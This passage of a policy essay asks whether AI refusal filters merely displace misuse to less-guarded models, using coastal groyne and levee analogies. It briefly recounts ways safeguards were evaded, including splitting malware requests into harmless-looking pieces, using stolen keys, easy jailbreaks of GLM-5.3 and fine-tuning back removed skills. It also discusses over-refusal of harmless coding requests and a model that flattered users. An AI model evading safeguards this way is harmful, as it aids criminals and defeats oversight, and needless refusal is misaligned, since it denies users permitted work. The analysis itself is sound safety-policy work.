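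Fable's weak recovery also doesn't show that refusals drove people away, because Hua's figures can't separate refusals from other causes. Hua selected developers who had tried Fable in its first days, when many were probably curious about a new model. Fable was also expensive. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thinks cost helps explain its low share of companies' spending in July. The new classifier may have put off some users as well.

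*Quantitative Analysis* reports that Anthropic's share of weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, fell from 20.7 per cent in the week of Fable's release to 17.6 per cent in late June. GLM's share rose from zero to 6.7 per cent, and the study concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

The study's figures do not support that conclusion. GLM's older model was already handling about 63 billion tokens (pieces of text) a day, nearly 2 per cent of the total, so GLM did not start from zero. Its weekly traffic then grew by about 1.7 trillion tokens, while Anthropic's fell by about 0.3 trillion from its peak. Even if all of Anthropic's net loss had gone to GLM, it would explain less than a fifth of GLM's growth. More customers may have left Anthropic than its net loss suggests if new ones replaced them, but total traffic would not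 show it.

The shift to Chinese models had also begun long before the order. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found that their share of the OpenRouter traffic it tracked had risen from 15 to 52 per cent in the year to April. GLM-5.2 was new and much cheaper than Fable 5, so it would probably have gained users in June anyway. OpenRouter's customers may also be unusually ready to switch, since the service exists to make switching easy. Anthropic seems to have kept its position better elsewhere. Bratton's *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* reports that the lead of Anthropic's coding tool was proving hard to overcome.

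Z.ai raised about $4 billion from investors in a July share sale, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). But nobody has shown how much of the company's appeal comes from refusals by American models rather than from price or quality.

Anthropic could get closer to an answer from its own records. The new classifier began blocking some harmless coding requests on 1 July, so the company could check whether users who had such requests blocked cancelled their subscriptions more often than similar users who had none blocked.

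### Can vetted access keep defenders?

The main reply from AI companies is to give defenders looser access once they have shown who they are. This supplies some of the context that a filter lacks. Anthropic and OpenAI run three main programmes:

| Programme | Who can get in | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Invited organisations, about 200 in all | Mythos models, for defensive work |
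| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Security professionals who apply and pass checks | Fewer refusals |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Companies and individuals who pass checks | Fewer refusals, with extra approval for riskier work such as writing exploits |

Glasswing's members include Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to Sivesind. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that OpenAI also has a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it made more permissive in June. Approved users still face some limits, and Thompson complains that the models' answers change from day to day even inside the programmes.

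Smaller users have more trouble getting exemptions. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes how Claude found a security flaw in his own product and was then blocked while helping him improve the product's security. To apply for an exemption, he would have had to send an identity document, wait several working days and give up any special limits on how long Anthropic keeps his data. Franke did not qualify for OpenAI's company scheme. He later learned of a separate route for individuals but declined its identity check, which he called humiliating.

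Approval can also come too late. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after the break-in, when the team had already done its analysis with GLM-5.2. A defender who might need a guarded model in an emergency has to apply in advance.

Access also depends on governments. The June order cut off Glasswing's members along with everyone else, and the 26 June exemption restored access to Mythos 5 for roughly 100 American organisations. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to readmit other members, including those abroad. Dozens of security leaders had warned that the crackdown could weaken American defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

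Glasswing has produced the clearest results. By late May its members had found 10,000 vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system and 271 flaws in an early version of Firefox. These figures don't show how many flaws have been fixed, and researchers could have found many of them without Mythos, though perhaps more slowly. The two verification programmes do not seem to have published comparable figures, or any estimate of how many defenders they have kept from leaving for less-guarded models.

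OpenAI is also trying to help defenders who may never apply. In June, it and the security company Trail of Bits announced Patch the Planet, a scheme to improve the security of open-source software. Maintainers of this software could benefit without using a restricted model themselves.

Some defenders will probably stay away whatever the programmes offer. Franke said he would accept an identity check only if he had no practical open alternative, so vetting may attract fewer people like him as open-weight models improve. Stagno's team doesn't want to send an undisclosed flaw to another company's computers, and vetting does not address that objection.

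## Where does the coastal analogy hold, and where does it break?

Refusals sometimes send both criminals and defenders to other models, so a filter, like a groyne, can have effects far from the place it protects. How much more we can infer from the coast depends on what else the two cases have in common. In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse divided analogies into three parts, using terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that the positive analogy consists of known similarities, the negative analogy of known differences, and the neutral analogy of features of the familiar case that may or may not hold in the new one.

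In 1749, for example, Benjamin Franklin listed 12 properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, such as its colour and crooked path. Metal points attracted electricity, but nobody knew whether they attracted lightning, so that feature was neutral. Franklin guessed that they did and called for an experiment.

Hesse thought such a guess needed more than a long list of similarities to justify it. She wanted some of the similarities to be observable without any theory, a requirement the Encyclopedia describes as too strict. The known similarities also had to be causally connected to the feature being guessed at, and the new case could not lack anything essential to the familiar one.

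### What coasts and refusals have in common

Protecting one place can harm others. When Fable's safeguards spoiled Z.ai's attempt to copy its hacking skills, Z.ai's staff took most of their answers from another American company's model. Flood defences can have a similar effect. In a computer model reported by Stanford News (2021), a seawall at San Jose caused $723 million of extra flood damage elsewhere around San Francisco Bay during a single high tide.

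The party that builds the protection often doesn't see the harm it shifts to others. For years, residents of Pike County, Missouri, blamed their floods on a levee district across the Mississippi in Illinois, which had raised its levees above the authorised height. *New model shows towns on the wrong side of an Illinois levee*, by Song, Shaw and colleagues, reports that the Army Corps of Engineers needed a $500,000 computer model to test such claims. A geographer used the model to estimate that the extra levee height would make a flood like that of 1993 rise 15 to 50 centimetres higher in Pike County, according to St. Louis Public Radio (2018). The levee district's superintendent dismissed such work as hypothetical. An AI company is in a similar position because its logs cover only its own models. But unlike Pike County's residents, who could identify the levee district they blamed, victims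 of AI misuse rarely learn which model the attacker used, let alone which one refused first.

The surroundings also affect how much harm moves. On a coast where waves arrive almost head-on, groynes cause only minor erosion nearby. Where waves break at more than about 50 degrees, a long groyne protects a stretch roughly as long as itself and greatly increases erosion downdrift, according to Coastal Wiki. Location also matters for flooding. Garcia (2024), in *Knock-On Flood Threat Gets 4-Inch Reality Check*, reports that knock-on flooding in San Francisco Bay may be far smaller than people fear. One engineer traces the fear to experience with rivers, whose narrow channels have little room to store water. For a refusal, the surroundings are the other models available, and it does the most to stop misuse when none of them can do the task.

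Finally, deciding separately can leave everyone worse off. Hui, Lund and Madani, in *Game theory and risk-based leveed river system planning with noncooperation*, modelled a stretch of California's Cosumnes River with identical farmland on both banks. If each owner ignored the other, both would build levees 3.1 metres high. A joint plan would need only 2.7 metres on each side, because water that spills over one bank spares the other. Rivalry can push the levees higher still. "The higher you build, the higher the next guy has to build," Pike County's emergency manager told St. Louis Public Radio.

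AI companies that act alone may build too little protection rather than too much. Suppose two companies offer equally good models, and a filter would cost each $3 million a year in lost lawful customers. If only one adds a filter, most of the people it blocks move to the other model, and harm falls by only $2 million. If both add one, harm falls by $10 million. The two filters together would cost $6 million, less than the harm they prevent, but the first company to add one would lose $3 million to prevent $2 million in harm.

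### Where the two cases differ

A groyne only redistributes sand, but the total amount of attempted misuse can change, because people can abandon an attempt or make one they would never have considered without an easy tool, as many of Grok's users apparently did. For Hesse, a difference like this could make the analogy unacceptable. Physicists once developed the theory of heat by analogy with the flow of a fluid, and she held that they could no longer accept that analogy once they discovered that the total amount of heat can change, because the theory of fluids depends on a fixed amount.

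By that standard, it's a mistake to argue that refusals must move misuse because groynes move erosion. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that what counts as essential depends on how people use an analogy. The fixed amount of sand is essential to a prediction that all the harm will move, but it matters much less to the advice that a company should look for harm beyond its own model.

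The analogy also breaks because people, unlike waves, make choices. A person may give up for fear of arrest, and a ban or a prison sentence can stop someone who would otherwise have carried on. People can also study a filter to find a way past it, which waves can't do with a groyne. Claude refused an Iranian malware developer, but he had more success when he split his work into harmless-looking pieces.

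Sand moves to the next beach along the shore, but a refused user can switch to any other available model. Most people probably choose the easiest model that is good enough for the task. A fraudster who needs fluent emails might pick a free chatbot, while someone who needs a browser exploit might pay for a server to run GLM-5.3. The same refusal can send two people to different models, so AI has no fixed downdrift side where a researcher could look for the damage.

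People also find alternatives at different speeds. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the effects of a company keeping a powerful model's weights private. This differs from a refusal but also leads people to look for a substitute. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average to find an adequate one, and ordinary defenders 1.43 years. After a year, 61 per cent of the attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would have a substitute. The search times are assumed rather than measured, but they show how a restriction could hold back defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop. It could still be worthwhile, because casual misusers may find no substitute.

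A groyne harms the next beach by trapping sand that would have protected it. A filter can do similar harm when it blocks lawful use. When hosted models refused to analyse the attack on Hugging Face, they withheld help that would have protected the company. But when a filter turns away a criminal, any harm to others comes from misuse that moves to another model. In this respect, the analogy fits blocked defenders better than blocked criminals.

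### What nobody knows yet

Several features of the coast belong to Hesse's neutral category, meaning it is not known whether AI misuse shares them. Misuse that moves to less-guarded models might do more damage than the filter prevented, as the losses downdrift of Ocean City exceeded the gains updrift, but nobody has measured this. It is also not known whether the effect of refusals spreads over time, as erosion does. It could, for instance, if money from refused customers pays for improvements to less-guarded models.

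The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that evidence of how well safeguards work across real uses is also limited, and that developers vary widely in how much they disclose.

Displaced misuse may do less damage than displaced erosion, partly because criminal markets can become saturated. Hughes and colleagues found encouraging signs that this saturation, along with guardrails, is limiting new kinds of AI-related harm. If fraudsters who switch models compete with others for the same victims, total losses may rise more slowly than the number of attempts.

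### Is a filter more like a groyne, a seawall or a levee?

A river levee has more in common with a refusal filter than a groyne does, but a groyne is the obvious example of how protecting one place can damage another. It acts on something passing by, as a filter acts on incoming requests, and the damage often appears right beside it.

| | Groyne | Seawall | River levee | Refusal filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
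| What it holds back | Drifting sand | Waves, and the land behind it | Floodwater | Harmful requests |
| How it can hurt others | They receive less sand | They receive less sand | They receive more water | They receive more misuse |
| Who is most exposed | The next beach downdrift | Nearby beaches | Places with lower levees | Victims of people using the easiest adequate model |

A seawall resembles a filter in that it keeps out a threat and doesn't fill up. Erosion can be severe just beyond the wall's ends, much as attackers look for requests just outside what a filter recognises. The wall also leaves the cause of the erosion in place, as a filter does a criminal's motive. Coastal Wiki's *Seawalls and revetments* adds that if a wall collapses at one point in a storm, more land can wash away than if nobody had built it. Similarly, a filter could lead to more harm than having none if a company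 trusted it enough to release a more dangerous model and somebody then found a jailbreak.

But a seawall harms other beaches mainly by withholding sand, whereas the harm a filter causes elsewhere by turning away criminal users doesn't come from a shortage.

A levee keeps out harmful floodwater and can send it to places with weaker defences. In the flood model by Hui and colleagues, the side with the lower levee takes all the remaining flood risk. The cheapest plan overall puts the lower levee on the side with less to lose, though owners on that side may need compensation. A less-guarded AI model is like that lower levee, except that the people harmed rarely decided how well to guard it.

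Levees can also reduce total damage while making some places worse off. *Midwest Flood* (1995), a review by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), reports that 157 of the 193 Army Corps levees in the area flooded in 1993 held back the water and prevented an estimated $7.4 billion of damage. Simulations also suggested that farm levees had raised the flood's peak at St. Louis by up to 82 centimetres. Corps officials said their levees and reservoirs together reduced flooding overall. The Corps was judging its own work, and the $7.4 billion doesn't appear to subtract damage the levees caused elsewhere.

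Deterrence and arrests are roughly equivalent to the reservoirs, since they reduce the number of people attempting misuse as reservoirs reduce the water in a flood. If many refused users give up, little harm is left to move to less-guarded models, but if almost all of them carry on, a filter is more like a levee on a narrow river with no reservoir.

Some levees do more harm than good. Scientific American's *Walling Off One Coastal Area Can Flood Another* describes a plan to protect a highway beside San Francisco Bay. In a computer model, putting the road on a levee instead of a raised causeway increased total damage by $293 million in a single high tide, more than outweighing the benefit to the protected area. The levee comparison therefore allows for a refusal to do either net good or net harm, whereas the idealised groyne always moves exactly as much erosion as it prevents.

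Even so, a refusal filter may make some people give up on misuse, whereas water held back by a levee has to go somewhere else. Raising every levee on a river can therefore make the flood higher.

### What the analogy wrongly predicts

The coastal analogy breaks when a filter is removed, because total misuse can grow. Grok produced far more sexualised images than the leading deepfake sites could have lost to it. If the analogy held, a chatbot that stopped refusing would only draw misuse away from other tools and leave the total unchanged, just as removing a groyne can let the sand it trapped move again and feed the beaches downdrift.

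The two problems also change differently over time. Erosion downdrift slows as a groyne fills, but a filter's benefit tends to shrink as less-guarded models improve, because both d and k in the earlier formula rise. The company can regain some of that benefit by releasing a stronger guarded model, since blocked users again have no close substitute for its new abilities.

Some coastal remedies would be harmful if AI companies copied them. Engineers at Ocean City carry sand past the inlet to the island that lacks it. An AI company would do the equivalent by passing refused requests to another company's model, as the developer of the covert platform for life scientists did. The remedy makes more sense for lawful users, and vetted access is a version of it.

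The analogy is perhaps most misleading about what happens when more companies add filters, because the last filter could prevent more harm than all the others combined. Suppose ten models are equally good and nine of them refuse to help a criminal. He loses almost nothing by using the tenth. If that one refuses too, he has to find a way past a filter, settle for a weaker tool, do the work by hand or give up. On a coast, a longer row of groynes causes more erosion beyond the last one, which wrongly suggests that each new filter merely adds to the misuse of whichever models remain unguarded.

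## What can one AI company do alone, and what needs common action?

A company's filter can seem pointless if a rival's equally good model will help anyone the company refuses. OpenAI's safety policy includes a version of this argument, and Anthropic used a similar one in 2026 when it dropped a promise to pause development.

### When a rival has no safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe to release. It covers only severe harm, meaning events that kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or that cause economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. Models that reach a "High" level of ability in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks need strong safeguards before release, and those that reach the "Critical" level also need them during development.

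If another developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

There is a reasonable case for such a clause. Suppose misuse of a model would cause $10 million of harm without a filter, and the filter costs lawful users $3 million. If 60 per cent of the blocked attempts move to other models and do half as much harm there, the filter prevents $7 million of harm. Now suppose a rival releases a nearly equal model with no safeguards, and 90 per cent of the attempts move and do 95 per cent as much harm. The filter then prevents about $1.5 million of harm, about half of what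 it costs lawful users.

But this reasoning is weakest for the harms the framework covers. In the example, the filter still prevents 14.5 per cent of the harm. Preventing that much may not justify annoying thousands of programmers if the harm is petty fraud, but it probably does if the harm is an epidemic.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. One objection to such clauses is that each release lowers the baseline for the next. Suppose companies take turns releasing models, and each accepts a 5 per cent increase in overall risk because it seems too small to matter. After ten releases, the risk is 63 per cent higher. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival helps only a little, since it is easy to be more protective than a company with no filter.

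A fixed baseline would prevent this drift, and OpenAI uses one for part of its assessment. It judges whether a model reaches the High level in biology by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release in 2026 doesn't affect the result. But when judging whether the safeguards are good enough, OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The framework does not repeat the clause's conditions there, so in principle OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards without announcing an adjustment.

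The clause's future is uncertain. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical level (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In late September it was still working on a framework for its newer safety practices (OpenAI, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). It does not appear to have published a replacement for the clause.

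OpenAI has also given no public sign of using the clause. By September, Z.ai was already selling access to GLM-5.3, whose safeguards proved weak. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) nonetheless describes stricter protection for Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level. In the company's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

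### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's decision concerned pauses rather than filters. The company committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of ability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic (2026) released a new version on 24 February, and Semafor reports that it replaced the pledge with more flexible responses.

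Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* argues that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer), and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. The July 2026 edition still formally addresses rivals' conduct, in an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

This argument is stronger for a long pause than for a refusal filter. A company that stops development for a year may fall so far behind that it has little influence on the industry, whereas a company with a strict filter loses some customers. Anthropic's conduct fits that distinction. Less than four months after dropping the pledge, it released Fable 5 with a larger safety margin in its filters than any earlier model.

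Every company can make the same argument. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation, according to Semafor. If all companies act on that belief, none will pause, even if they would all prefer a joint pause. OpenAI has since discussed proposals for a joint slowdown, but it will probably struggle to get every leading developer to agree, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*.

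Short pauses are evidently possible without an agreement. In August 2026 OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Similarly, some seaside towns import sand because their own beaches need it, even though it also benefits a neighbour who pays nothing.

### What one company can still achieve

A company whose model is months ahead can give defenders time to prepare, even if every rival's model is unguarded. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this period a "defender's window". Its value depends on how many flaws people fix before it closes.

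Early results were discouraging. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and had confirmed 1,587 serious flaws by 22 May 2026, according to Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute. By then it had reported an estimated 530 to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. At that pace, fixing all 530 would take about ten months from the model's announcement in April, longer than the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI found for open-weight models in July. The pace probably improved, since many of the reports were new, but several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Paying for more maintainers might therefore protect people better than another month's delay.

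One company can also detect and report misuse of its own model, whatever its rivals do. In OpenAI's framework, monitoring is a separate safeguard for cases in which a model complies with a harmful request, meant to let the company stop the user before the harm grows too large. Monitoring remains useful as long as many criminals keep using guarded models. Anthropic's investigators could describe how attackers split up their requests and used stolen keys because those attackers were still using Claude.

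Finally, a company can show that a safeguard is workable, and legislators can more easily require something that a successful company already does. GovAI notes that voluntary safety frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

The company can also help by publishing how much computing power the safeguard uses. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power it needs. A rival without this monitoring could do the same work with about a sixth less. The monitoring is meant largely to catch models that act without permission, so filters against misuse may need much less computing power. But a saving of a sixth gives competitors a reason to leave a safeguard out unless everyone has to include it.

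### Measures that reach less-guarded models

None of this changes what a less-guarded model will do. Most measures that could change that, or make such models harder to obtain, need other developers, hosting sites or governments to act. Each measure has a rough counterpart on the coast.

| Measure | Coastal counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving hazardous material out of training data | Filling a groyne with imported sand during construction | Users can put the missing knowledge back |
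| Giving limited access before releasing the weights | Building a row of groynes in stages | Engineers can shorten a groyne, but developers cannot recall weights |
| Removing dangerous models from hosting sites | Regular dredging to carry sand past an inlet | People can upload the same model under another name |
| A minimum standard for safeguards | Basic design rules for groynes | Attackers adapt, so the standard needs frequent revision |
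| Sharing threat intelligence | Combining the sediment budgets of neighbouring coasts | The data concern people, who have a right to privacy |
| Laws on releasing weights | Planning by littoral cell | Downloads cross every border |

### Filtering what a model learns

Moonshot tried the first of these measures with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data and that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent.

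The filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but removed only about a sixth of its gain over the older model. It would make little difference to an attacker who can try again. If attempts were independent, two tries would produce at least one success 96 per cent of the time with the filtered model and 99 per cent with the unfiltered one. Moonshot published the weights in November, so users can also try to restore the missing skills through fine-tuning.

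Filtering training data seems to work better in biology. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, review studies in which it greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, though it was ineffective in another test, on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. They conclude that removing a whole scientific field can give lasting protection, while removing narrower topics or examples of bad behaviour does not. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

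Hacking may be so hard to filter out because a developer could remove every hacking manual from the training data and still produce a model that is good at hacking by teaching it to find bugs. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2 through fine-tuning alone and deliberately rewarded it for finding software flaws. Its score on a test of building exploits rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent, more than the company had intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

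The computing power needed to filter training data may be only a small obstacle. One method that Casper and colleagues describe used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also threw out many harmless documents. A developer has to filter the data before training, because it is difficult to remove knowledge once a model has learned it.

### Delaying the download

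Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. In August 2026 it began selling hosted access, while vetted security partners had two weeks to evaluate the model before the company published the weights. During that time Z.ai could still monitor users and change the safeguards.

Casper and colleagues favour this kind of release because a developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans. They note that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because the model's weights were public and people were downloading them more than 3 million times a month.

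However, two weeks gives defenders little time. According to Aspen Digital, the median time to fix a flaw that attackers are known to exploit has risen to 43 days, about three times as long. A two-week delay would also widen a capability gap of four to seven months by only 7 to 12 per cent. The delay did not give GLM-5.3 strong safeguards either, since simple techniques got past its safeguards in most of Anthropic's tests that September.

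A longer delay need not be expensive, because the developer can sell hosted access in the meantime. The main commercial risk is that another open-weight developer publishes first and takes the users. If the leading open-weight developers all agreed to wait three months, none would lose users to the others by waiting, and defenders would gain far more time than they did with GLM-5.3.

### Taking models down

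Hosting sites can act after a developer has released a model, but their record is mixed. Hugging Face removed one version of GLM-5.3 built for cyberattacks but left similar ones up, and many models that Civitai banned remained available elsewhere.

Casper and colleagues note that withdrawing a model can still make it much less accessible, even though existing copies remain. This matters most for beginners, who may not know where else to look.

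Hugging Face's rules depend largely on what a model is designed to do, so a maker can avoid attention by writing a bland description. The site could instead test what uploaded models will do. It could test only altered versions of the strongest models, rather than thousands of uploads, because the others are unlikely to enable much new harm. It could then limit those versions to verified accounts.

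But a complete ban would hurt safety research. To measure how dangerous a model could be, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, and outside researchers need such versions too.

Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers are another place to intervene. In October 2026, OpenAI proposed that governments require these companies, as well as developers, to secure the systems they control. Depending on the details, such a rule could cover a business like Abliteration, which sells access to a model with many of its safeguards removed, but it would not cover a criminal who runs a model on his own hardware.

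### A minimum standard

FAR.AI's minimum standard for developers of leading models requires a model to withstand common, easily found jailbreaks for requests about cyberattacks and weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Timm and colleagues included only attacks that a developer can stop with publicly described methods that more than one company already uses. Like their tests, the standard leaves out adaptive jailbreaks, so meeting it does not make a model secure.

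Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell well short of the standard. But the researchers found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, both from the previous generation, so the standard is achievable. If the companies with weaker safeguards met it too, misuse could fall substantially, because closing the last easy option prevents more misuse than closing one of many. The standard offers less protection once a model's weights are public.

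The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. The index covers much more than refusals, so it does not rank models by how easily people can misuse them. But the failing companies are in three different countries, which suggests that no single government could bring every weak developer up to a common standard.

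FAR.AI cannot enforce its standard, so it relies on publicity. A large customer could give the standard more force by refusing to buy models that fail it. OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a common system for rating jailbreaks, which would make their results easier to compare.

### Warning other companies

When Z.ai's staff gave up on copying Fable's skills and turned to another American company's model, a quick warning with their methods and payment details might have helped that company find them. Sharing such information directly addresses displacement, because it helps companies track people who move from one hosted model to another.

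OpenAI and Anthropic already publish accounts of misuse, but often too late to stop a campaign, as in the Takaichi case. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common rules on reporting incidents. No company seems to have published how many users it has banned because of another company's warning, so the benefit of sharing warnings is unmeasured.

Companies should share the results of investigations rather than lists of everyone a filter has blocked. Lawful users may far outnumber criminals on such a list. If every company barred everyone on it, the lawful users would lose access to all the guarded models and have a strong reason to try a less-guarded one.

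### What the law requires

Few rules deal directly with the release of weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, surveyed the main jurisdictions in July 2025:

| Place | Position in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| European Union | The AI Act covers open-weight models, and a voluntary code advises developers to take safety measures before release |
| United States | Voluntary guidelines, with no enforceable rules specifically for open-weight models |
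| China | Rules for generative AI cover open and closed models but focus on content, intellectual property and users' rights |
| United Kingdom | No specific framework, though a government institute tests advanced models |

The European code focuses on the period before release, but it does not guarantee good practice. Mistral had reportedly committed to it, yet came last in the 2026 safety index.

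California and New York have since adopted laws on frontier AI. In June 2026, a US executive order set up a voluntary scheme in which companies share their most capable models with the government up to 30 days before release. Early access would give officials time to warn defenders, but developers can decline to take part.

In July, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful models to keep the technical ability to shut them down. No developer can shut down copies on other people's computers. If the bill applied to open-weight models, it could effectively ban publishing the weights of the strongest ones.

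### The cost to research and competition

Common rules can burden the people who benefit from open models. Casper and colleagues point out that open weights spread control over AI more widely and let independent researchers study models close to the frontier. The economic benefit is harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open science brings the EU economy €65–95 billion a year, but found few studies of open-weight AI itself.

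Rules with a fixed cost also favour large companies. A $2 million safety assessment would take 0.02 per cent of a company's annual revenue if that revenue were $10 billion, but 20 per cent if it were $10 million. OpenAI may have been sincere when it called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, but it could also afford those rules more easily than most of its competitors.

Rules based on a model's abilities, which OpenAI says it wants, would reduce this burden. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers should have to show more evidence of safety before releasing the weights of more capable models. Most open-weight models would then have to meet few requirements. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others, and the smallest could hardly help anyone break into a well-defended company.

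The strongest open-weight models would still face restrictions, and a national ban on them could do more harm than good. In July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. If a ban had been in force that month, Hugging Face might not have been able to use GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack on its systems, while criminals who had already downloaded the model could have kept using it.
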